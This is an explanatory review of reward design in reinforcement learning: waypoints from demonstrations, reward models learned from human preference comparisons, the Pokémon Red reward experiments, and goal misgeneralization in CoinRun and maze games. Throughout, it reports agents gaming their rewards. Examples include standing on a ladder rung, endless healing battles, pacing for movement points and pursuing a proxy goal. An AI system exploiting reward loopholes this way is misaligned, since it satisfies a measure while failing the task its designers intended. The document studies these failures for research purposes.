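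Go-Explore's very high scores partly reflect repetition. The game has three unique levels, followed by levels that are nearly identical, so an agent can keep adding points without solving anything new. Reaching the end of the third level is more informative than a high score. *First return, then explore* reports that the exploration phase got that far using the cells described above, but this shows only that a route exists.

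It is also unclear how reliably Salimans and Chen's method works. Their result took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not repeat it often enough to measure how much the results varied. They report in an accompanying post that some runs failed to learn the game. They also could not find settings that worked for the whole of Pitfall, another exploration game. Aytar and colleagues' agent averaged 76,813 points in Pitfall with both rewards and 54,912 with waypoints alone.

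### How far apart to place the waypoints

Widely spaced waypoints bring back the problem of sparse rewards. If a game requires 60 correct choices, each between two actions, random play needs about a thousand tries to get from one waypoint to the next when they are 10 choices apart, but about a billion when they are 30 apart.

Closely spaced waypoints shorten the searches but hold the agent to the demonstrator's route. Aytar and colleagues' videos ran at about 15 frames per second, with roughly one waypoint per second, or about 560 in a ten-minute video. Only the next two waypoints counted, so an agent that took a shortcut past two in a row would earn nothing more from the video unless it went back. Accepting matches further ahead would allow longer shortcuts, but a mistaken match could then skip a necessary step, such as taking the key.

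How closely the agent copies the demonstrator also depends on what each waypoint specifies. Cassie's 19 waypoints gave only the position of its pelvis. The pelvis followed the recording closely, but the feet moved very differently. The robot also learned to land on its feet after starting slightly above the ground, which the recording did not show. Specifying fewer features lets the agent depart from the demonstration in these ways, but it also leaves more ways to arrive in an invalid state.

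When a task depends on timing, it matters how the designer divides the recording into waypoints. Suppose the demonstrator stands still for five seconds until a gate opens. If the designer spaces waypoints by distance, the wait doesn't appear in them at all. Placing one every second produces about five waypoints with nearly the same screen, which the agent can collect in a fraction of a second. Either way, the agent has to learn to wait by trial and error, unless the designer includes the open gate in the next waypoint.

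## Reward functions learned from human judgements

Some goals are easier to recognise than to program. A designer can show people pairs of short clips of an agent playing, ask which clip is better, and train a network to give rewards that match their answers. But people tend to favour clips in which the agent is about to succeed, so the network may learn to reward the agent for being about to succeed.

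### From choices to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this method practical for Atari games and simulated robots. The agent plays and learns from the network's current rewards. Meanwhile, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play. For each pair, the person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The network keeps training on all the answers collected so far.

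The network assigns a reward to every step. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of those rewards over clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two options have equal reward sums, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. An option whose sum is higher by 1 has a 73% probability of being chosen, and one whose sum is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

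Choices between clips of the same length don't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same number to every step raises both sums equally. In a game that can end early, though, the added number can act as a reward for survival. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a maze where the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step changes this to +1, which rewards the agent for staying in the maze. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from their agents.

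### Why people choose promising endings

The formula assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this assumption is odd for chess. If only winning is rewarded, two clips from the middle of a game have the same total reward, yet most players would prefer the one that ends in a better position.

Knox and colleagues tested an alternative, in which people judge a clip by its regret:

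regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the best return still available from a state. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2. The first has a regret of 0 because the player could not have done better. The second has a regret of 4 because the player lost 2 by stepping away and will lose another 2 by walking back.

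The researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, including its rewards, and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. When the reported prediction errors are converted to probabilities, the regret formula gave people's choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for a coin toss. The gap between the two formulas is modest, but even among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people leaned towards the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. They knew the rewards, so ignorance of the scoring is unlikely to explain this.

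### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined choices between short clips of play with recordings of an expert player. The agent first imitated the recordings and then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. In the fullest version, the reward network learned from 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. At the paper's assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the labelling takes about nine hours, and the clips cover less than 1% of the agent's play.

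In most runs, a program compared the clips and chose the one that scored higher in the game. Contractors made the comparisons in the other runs. Some runs also added automatic preferences for the expert's clips over the agent's early ones.

The table compares scores from runs that used the program's answers and the automatic ones with scores from the same learning algorithm using the game's own reward. The last column describes a later test in which the reward network stopped learning.

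| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Game's reward | Learned reward, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | No clear gain |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | No clear gain |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | No clear gain |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Much worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | No clear gain |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Much worse |
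| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | No clear gain |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | No clear gain |

Without the recordings, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because two clips without any points give the network little to learn from. In Seaquest, the submarine never learned to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues had also hidden the ends of episodes and replaced them with a small penalty. This penalty was smaller than what the agent gained by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

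### The ladder and the suspect

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze its weights and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the reward network, and their predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the agent's behaviour in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, occasionally jumping towards the suspect but never catching them.

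Marklund and colleagues attribute the ladder case to the network having learned to reward states from which a reward is expected. They treat the near misses in Private Eye as a separate problem. There, the network rewards the agent for almost catching the suspect, which is closer to a false positive.

However, the ladder's reward probably didn't come from human foresight, because the frozen networks appear to come from the runs in which a program compared the clips, counting only points scored inside each clip. Ibarz and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the network gets the timing of rewards slightly wrong and some games let an agent exploit this.

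If every clip in which the player takes the key also shows one step on the top rung, a reward of 1 for the key predicts the same choices as rewards of 0.5 for the rung and 0.5 for the key. The comparisons can distinguish these two reward functions only if they include clips of a player who reaches the rung and leaves the key. Under the second function, an agent that stands on the rung for 1,000 steps collects 500, while a player who climbs past it and takes the key collects 1. The automatic answers may have added to the problem, since they favoured places on the expert's route whether or not those places earned points.

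Christiano and colleagues had seen rewards spread in the same way in simulated robots. Their agents, trained with 1,400 comparisons, did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward, perhaps because the network rewarded whatever usually came before a high reward. Marklund and colleagues cite this result as evidence that human choices depend on expected rewards, but a program made those comparisons too, so the choices people made in the delivery game are better evidence.

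### What continued feedback corrects

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. If comparisons continue during training, an agent that spends half its time on the ladder appears there in about half of the sampled clips. The program then rates those clips no better than other clips without points, and the reward for the rung falls. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the program's answers were wrong, but the scores recovered.

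The correction depends on how many comparisons are still arriving. The published schedule works out to roughly 50 pairs per 100,000 steps early in training and five near the end, so a loophole that the agent discovers late takes longer to close. Christiano and colleagues found that agents could go wrong if all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

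Continued feedback does not correct a learned reward function if the judges themselves prefer clips that only look like progress. The contractors in Ibarz and colleagues' study were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, yet they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. This produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which did not reduce the game score, and the agent became passive.

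These failures occurred while feedback was still coming in, so the finding about frozen feedback applies only to errors that the judge would recognise. Each combination of game and amount of human feedback had only one run. In addition, 5% to 10% of the contractors' answers were plain mistakes, which did particular harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Judging play by how promising it looks can also help. In the driving game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car. Christiano and colleagues' contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

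### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state game to work out when rewarding good prospects does serious damage. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1 and the goal gives M. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move to the next. A move from the common state succeeds with probability ε, a move from the intermediate state always reaches the goal, and the goal always returns the agent to the common state. The game never ends, and the agent maximises its average reward per step.

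Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its true average reward is (20 − 1) ÷ 102, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the intermediate state instead of −1. Under the proxy, the same policy averages 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate state averages 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible in this game. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the intermediate state has the same effect, even though 0.2 is only a hundredth of the reward at the goal.

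Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward with value if, after stretching and shifting its scale, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. A state's value here is the reward that the best policy expects from that state onwards, after subtracting its long-run average from every step. The table sets the common state's value to 0, which changes nothing about which policy is best.

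| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The intermediate state is only one step from the goal, so its value is almost as high. Mixing in 10% of that value is enough to turn a reward of −1 into nearly 1. With these numbers, the agent stays at the intermediate state once β passes about 0.06.

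Theorem 1 generalises this within the three-state game. However small the minimum degree of conflation, the policy that maximises the proxy gets a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof assumes M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3. For β = 0.1, this means a goal worth more than 900, which is far more than the example needs.

Theorem 2 shows how conflation can come from the standard way of fitting rewards. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state, and that the network assigns rewards to states. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states in the game. The starting state's reward cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The network has no separate term for value, so training fits its rewards to these differences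 in value. With unlimited data, its rewards equal the values plus a constant, so β is 1.

Theorem 3 applies these learned rewards to the three-state game. The agent stays at the intermediate state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. In the example, staying gives a reward of 18.63 per step, while moving on gives an average of 0.38.

### How far the theorems reach

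Marklund and colleagues suggest two conditions that make a game vulnerable:

- Some highly rewarded states are hard to visit often.
- Some promising states are easy to visit often, but their true reward is well below average.

Montezuma's Revenge roughly fits. The game has further levels and its keys reappear in time, although Marklund and colleagues describe the key as a reward that the agent can never collect again because the game ends once the level is complete. But an agent can stand on a ladder at every step, which is another form of the looping condition for repeated rewards.

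The theorems cover only the three-state game. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. With longer clips, even the standard method would learn a blend of the two instead of the values alone.

The result also depends on the use of average reward. Most game-playing agents discount later rewards, which makes staying forever less attractive. In the example with a proxy reward of 1, an agent with γ = 0.99, the setting in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, still stays at the intermediate state, because staying is worth 100 and moving on about 41. With γ = 0.95, staying is worth 20 and moving on about 23, so the agent goes to the goal. With the fully learned reward of 18.63, both agents would stay.

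### Rewards for good moves

A learned reward does less harm if it scores actions instead of states. The optimal advantage of an action is the return from taking it and playing perfectly afterwards, minus the return from playing perfectly throughout. The best action in any state therefore scores 0, and every other action scores less. In the three-state example, moving on scores 0 and staying at the intermediate state scores about −1.19.

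If people judge clips by regret, a network that scores actions learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that using the exact advantage as an ordinary reward preserves the best policies, because the best actions receive 0 and all others receive less. Potential-based shaping produces the same reward when each state's potential is its true value.

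The same human choices can lead to either outcome. If two clips start in the same state and moves have predictable results, judging them by regret gives the same answers as judging them by rewards plus the value of the final state, because the value of the starting state cancels. A network that takes only states as input has to express those answers as rewards for states, as in Theorem 2, while one that also takes actions can express them as rewards for moves. Ibarz and colleagues left actions out of their network because including them had not improved performance.

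An approximate advantage function can still fail as a reward, because errors may make the best action's advantage slightly more or less than 0 in some states. Suppose walking back and forth between two squares should earn a total of −2, but errors raise it to 0.02. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more and more by repeating this loop and never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the episode, even in a game where it should keep playing.

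Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small grid games with simulated choices. They compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

Errors did not usually ruin the agent's performance. After the network had trained on 100,000 error-free choices, Q-learning even learned faster from an approximate advantage than from the true reward. Adding clips that continue past the end of the game, with a reward of 0 for every extra step, moved the best action's score closer to 0 and improved the results considerably. Knox and colleagues still warn that a bias towards or against ending the episode often remains, and they consider it simpler and safer to take the highest-scoring action.

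### Fitting reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the formula that predicts people's choices. Their network learns a reward for each step and a separate value for the last state of a clip. The formula uses the sum of both, but the agent trains only on the reward. The value can then account for a preference for the top of the ladder without adding to the agent's reward.

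The test used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The method recovered the same reward from both people's choices. It would also work for people who judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, since the learned values would all be equal.

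The method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. The grid had only 25 states, yet this is more than twice as many comparisons as Ibarz and colleagues used for a whole Atari game. Larger differences in value slowed learning further. Comparing clips that end in the same state sped learning up, because the final values cancel, but two clips of an Atari game rarely end on exactly the same screen.

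The simulated people also followed the assumed formula exactly, apart from random variation. Real people may judge partly by regret, and if they do and their beliefs about the game are wrong, this method may learn the wrong reward. A separate value would not fix the timing errors that probably caused the ladder problem, either. The program that compared those clips assigned no value to their endings, so the network could still have split the reward for the key between the key and the rung.

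## Pokémon Red: what each intermediate reward did to play

A long game usually needs several intermediate rewards at once, and a designer can't easily tell what each one does without changing them one at a time. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them in battles, and must defeat eight gym leaders and then a champion. Four rewards got their agents through much of the first fifth of the game, but one of the four also led some agents into almost endless battles with the same wild Pokémon.

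### Four rewards for a fifth of the game

The agents had to complete seven milestones: reach Viridian Forest, beat Brock (the first gym leader), reach the cave at Mt. Moon, cross it to Cerulean City, beat Misty (the second gym leader), finish a quest for a character called Bill, and defeat a thief. An agent normally started with Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's. It saw the screen, a map of the places it had visited, its Pokémon's health and levels, and a list of completed events. Each step was one button press. An episode lasted 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 more for every event the agent completed.

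In the table, L is the sum of the levels of all the Pokémon the player is carrying. Each step's reward is presumably the increase in the level formula's value, not the full value.

| Reward | Formula | What pays as much as one event |
|---|---|---|
| Events, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest | 2 per event | 1 event |
| Navigation | 0.005 per map square new to the episode | 400 squares |
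| Healing | 2.5 × the sum, over all Pokémon carried, of health gained ÷ maximum health | 80% of one Pokémon's health |
| Levels | 0.5 × the smaller of L and 22 + (L − 22)/4 | 4 levels, or 16 once L has passed 22 |

Beating a gym leader counts as one event, so the agent earns more reward for healing a single Pokémon from near zero to full health than for winning a gym badge. It can also repeat the healing.

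Pleines and colleagues trained five agents in each setting and compared them with 30 playthroughs by skilled human players. The results below come from the best point in each setting's training, so they somewhat overstate how well all the agents performed. Agents started with Squirtle unless the table lists another Pokémon.

| Setting | Milestones, of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Finished Bill's quest | Heals per episode |
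|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 7.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 |
| All four rewards | 4.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% | 13 |
| No level reward | 4.6 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% | 12 |
| No healing reward | 3.9 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 1 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.0 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| No navigation reward | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 2.9 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
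| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 3.2 | 97% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Charmander, all four rewards | 3.1 | 69% | 53% | 2% | 17% | 26 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 3.7 | 94% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 3 |

### Too little exploration and too much

Without the navigation reward, agents visited an average of 35 squares and reached no milestone. With that reward set to ten times its normal value, they visited about 3,300 squares but beat Brock in only 4% of episodes. Visiting those squares earned them about 164 points, as much as completing 82 events. The human players completed about 50 events on average. The agents' strongest Pokémon averaged only level 9, compared with about 27 under the normal rewards.

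The right size for this reward also depends on episode length. An earlier agent, which co-author Peter Whidden showed in a 2023 video, did better with the larger navigation reward in episodes fixed at 81,920 steps. When Pleines and colleagues fixed the length of their own episodes in the same way, their agent also reached Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus because these used up steps it could spend finding new squares.

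*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another problem Whidden had run into when he rewarded the agent for novelty. The agent left its first room but then got stuck in one part of the starting town, where the animated scenery kept triggering the reward. Raising the novelty threshold fixed this, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Counting map squares avoids the problem because a moving flower doesn't change the player's coordinates.

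### The healing loop

When agents were rewarded for healing, those that started with Bulbasaur, a grass Pokémon, beat Brock in 95% of episodes but never got through Mt. Moon. They fought wild Zubats, which restore their own health by draining their opponent's. Bulbasaur has a similar move, so these fights could last almost indefinitely, and the agent collected a reward every time Bulbasaur gained health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center to restore its health, which earned another reward. These agents averaged 399 heals per episode. Without the healing reward, agents reached Cerulean City, which is past Mt. Moon, in 26% of episodes.

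The agent earned points for regaining health but lost none for taking damage. The same flaw made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. No published experiment used a potential-based reward, which would also have subtracted points for lost health.

Discounting made the loop harder to leave. With the discount factor (γ) of 0.997 that Pleines and colleagues used, an event 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.1 points now. Restoring 4% of Bulbasaur's health gives the same reward immediately.

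A reward that counts damage can still distort play when the agent is losing. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents that learned to battle from recorded games. Their health reward counted both losses and gains for both sides, and the result of the battle had a weight of 100. The agents still tended to use recovery moves in positions they had clearly lost. An agent in such a position can no longer get the reward for winning, so the small health rewards are most of what it can still earn. The paper reports this behavior but does not measure how often it happened.

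For Squirtle agents, the healing reward did more good than harm. Without it, they almost never entered a Pokémon Center, and their success against Misty fell from 27% to 7%. A player whose Pokémon all faint returns to the last Center visited, or to the starting town if there was none. This happened to the agents nine or ten times per episode, and those without the healing reward then had to walk the whole way back. The others had learned from the healing reward to move their restart point forward. A designer could probably have rewarded this directly, once per Center.

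Pleines and colleagues say that removing the healing reward generally reduces performance, except with Bulbasaur. Charmander looks like another exception, since its average rose from about 3.1 milestones to 3.7 without the reward. In at least one of the five Charmander runs with the reward, the agent stayed near the starting town, fighting wild Pokémon and going home to have the player's mother heal its team.

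### A level reward that may not have helped

Removing the level reward raised the average from 4.19 milestones to 4.60, the highest of any agent. However, the published success rates for the individual milestones add up to at most 4.31 in this setting, whereas in the other settings they match the stated average. Results also varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of five runs is uncertain by about 0.3 either way. The level reward therefore probably made little difference to progress.

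Agents trained with the level reward carried 3.5 Pokémon on average, compared with 1.6 for agents trained without it, but their strongest Pokémon reached almost the same level. This is because the reward adds up levels across the whole team. Catching a level-8 Pokémon early in the game earns 4 points, as much as beating two gym leaders. Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable level for facing Misty, but three Pokémon at levels 6, 8 and 8 also add up to 22, and none of them would be ready for her.

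They suggest that agents without the level reward concentrated on events. Most events in this part of the game are trainer battles, which raise levels anyway.

### Entering Bill's house and finishing his quest

Bill's quest takes three simple interactions in a fixed order, all inside his house. If the player leaves too early, the sequence starts again. Entering the house is necessary but not sufficient to complete the quest, and the two measures from the first section track entry and completion separately.

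| Agent | Entered the house | Finished the quest | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast text and no battle animations | 71% | 19% | 27% |
| With a memory of earlier steps | 49% | 48% | 98% |

The second agent got there less often than the first but almost always finished, so a designer who tracked only visits would have preferred the first. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the second agent's memory helped it keep track of the sequence, although both agents also received a list of completed events. Each training run with the memory took about 24 days of computing, compared with about 36 hours for the standard agent.

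### Consequences beyond the discount horizon

In a separate experiment, agents chose their own first Pokémon. They consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more.

Choosing a Pokémon earns 2 points for the event and 2.5 for its five levels. At γ = 0.997, delaying those 4.5 points by one step reduces their discounted value by about 0.0135. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so the 2 points for beating him have a discounted value of about 0.0002. Even if Squirtle guaranteed a win and Charmander a loss, the agent would get more discounted reward by choosing Charmander one step sooner.

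Pleines and colleagues describe this limit as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or about 333 steps. A reward at that distance keeps 37% of its value. With γ at 0.9995, the points for beating Brock would be worth about 0.45 at the moment of choice, far more than the agent loses by taking a step. They tried 0.9995 and two other values when tuning the agent and settled on 0.997. A longer horizon gives distant consequences more weight but makes returns harder to estimate.

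They propose making the choice of Pokémon a single action, so that all three take equally long. This would remove the bias towards Charmander, but the agent would still have to learn that Squirtle is better from a difference of only about 0.0002.

The horizon may also help explain why many agents skipped Misty. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to her difficulty and suggest a stronger reward for critical events. An agent gets 2 points for her badge, the same as for an optional errand, and can travel to the next city without it. It needs the badge later to cut down a tree that blocks the third gym. No agent in the study got past the tree, so none could have learned from experience what the badge was for.

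### Differences between runs

The healing loop with Bulbasaur and the failure without a navigation reward are the most reliable of these findings, because in each case every run had the same outcome. Several of the other averages combine very different runs. Agents that chose their own Pokémon beat Brock in 79% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. Four runs with a success rate near 99% and one that never succeeded would give the same figures.

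The same agents beat Misty in 29% of episodes, compared with 2% for agents that had to start with Charmander, although both groups ended up playing with Charmander. The first group also played through the game's opening errand, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Small differences elsewhere in the results also warrant caution, and all the results come from one game and one learning algorithm.

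### Loops and button presses in the 2026 PokeRL

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers a much shorter part of Pokémon Red. They trained separate agents to leave the player's house, walk to the tall grass outside town and win the first battle against a rival. In early tests, agents paced between two squares to collect small movement rewards, or pressed the same button over and over.

The published rewards include 0.2 for each square the agent moves, wherever it goes. Without penalties, 100 steps of pacing would earn 20, the same as reaching the tall grass. Dropping this distance reward would remove the incentive to pace, and the agent would still get separate rewards for reaching new squares. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the distance reward and added penalties for returning to a square too often, repeating a pattern of actions, and pressing one button more than a few times in a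 row. They also removed the Start and Select buttons. Large penalties had made training unstable, so they settled on values between 0.02 and 0.2.

The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%, and movement rose from 27% of actions to 68%. An episode counted as having loops if the agent visited the same square more than ten times or if more than 20 action patterns were detected. The penalties punish almost exactly these behaviors, so the fall in loops shows that the agents responded to the penalties, not that they played better. The final agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half, but there is no comparison with agents trained without the penalties.

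This system penalizes repeated presses of the same button after three in a row, but a player needs many such presses to advance through a long conversation. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person sometimes had to step in during conversations in testing, and the penalty may be one reason.

### The 2025 PokeRL and the whole game

An earlier project with the same name got much further. David Rubinstein, another co-author of the paper by Pleines and colleagues, documented it on a website in 2025. According to the site's closing page, *Results*, the project's agent beats the whole game "with a few caveats". This appears to be the furthest reinforcement learning has got in Pokémon Red without a language model.

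The main caveat is that scripts play parts of the game for the agent. *The Environment* lists scripts that supply unlimited money, throw away surplus items, solve the boulder puzzles, and teach and use the move for crossing water. The team had winning runs with each script switched off on its own, but no stable winning run with all of them off. They also kept many rewards based on their own knowledge of the game. They liked the rewards for entering particular maps least, but did not know how to replace them.

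*The Swarm* explains that whenever one agent completed a required objective during training, all the others loaded its saved game and continued from there. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing each of ten objectives. Among 100 agents, at least one will almost certainly complete each objective in turn, so the group finishes the game. An agent playing alone would complete all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. Training should raise those chances, but the team acknowledges that agents trained this way may not generalise, so it clears the saved games after every win.

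When agents share a saved game, they also share any mistake in it. The first agent to complete an objective might have a full bag with no room for an essential item, or too little money to enter an area it needs later. Either would be an invalid arrival, like the car facing the wall. *The Environment* lists both as ways to make the game impossible to finish. The scripts for items and money prevent these mistakes, which protects the whole group as well as the agent that would have made them.

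## Agents that learn a different goal from a correct reward

Goal misgeneralization can occur when a correct reward fits two goals equally well in every training level, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" in a game where the coin is always at the end. As soon as the two goals separate, the agent's reward drops, but it still skilfully pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, the CoastRunners boat scored highly on the reward it trained on, and an agent with a faulty image detector collects reward for its failures.

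### Why training cannot separate the two goals

When two goals coincide in the training levels, the agent earns the same reward for pursuing either, and more training on those levels doesn't change this. In a new level where the goals differ, its behavior depends on which goal was easier for its network and learning algorithm to learn.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents. They say the failure requires training varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new levels, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or encountered more often.

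*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) lists too little variety as a possible cause. This and the first condition can both hold, because a game can vary in one respect and not in another. If every level has new platforms and enemies but the coin never moves, the agent learns to jump and dodge in general but learns nothing about whether the coin matters.

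### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end beside a wall. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin could be in any accessible place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

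An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. These levels have little effect on the average reward. If an agent that always runs right hit the coin by luck in 40% of them (an invented figure), it would average 9.88 points per episode, compared with 10 for an agent that always got the coin.

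### Cheese, coloured lines and spare keys

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the trained mouse still went to that corner when they moved the cheese elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

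In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so it couldn't rely on position. In the test, it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted lines, and the training reward would have been the same if the designer had wanted yellow objects.

In the third game, opening a chest gives a reward and uses up one key, while picking up a key gives no reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

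The agent in this game learned to pursue keys without being rewarded for them, unlike the agent in the two-room game, which valued the key for its own sake only because the designer had added a reward for it.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in CoinRun, because an agent that falls into the first pit misses the coin but shows little about where it was heading. They counted a failure of skill when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and they measured these failures in the training levels. They counted a failure of goal when the coin had been moved and the agent went past it to the end.

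They also proposed a general test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some square, and the test averages over all the squares it might be heading for. In the second, the agent reacts to whatever is directly in front of it according to a fixed table, and the test averages over all such tables. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

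p(heading for a goal) = p(path if heading for a goal) ÷ [p(path if heading for a goal) + p(path if reacting)]

The test put the probability that an agent was heading for a goal at 99.99% when it walked straight to the goal's old position, and at 6.7% when it moved at random until it came across a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues scripted both kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid, so these results check the test itself and don't show how trained agents behave. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

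The same improvement can affect failures of skill and failures of goal differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a model of what its moves will do. A more accurate model should reduce failures of skill, but if the agent also has a biased idea of what is rewarding, the better model will help it reach the wrong goal.

### Why average return can overlook rare levels

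CoinRun needed only a few levels with a moved coin, but other games may need many more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how the required share of such levels depends on how the training levels are chosen.

A level is non-distinguishing if every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if at least one best policy for the proxy is not a best policy for the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, since a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

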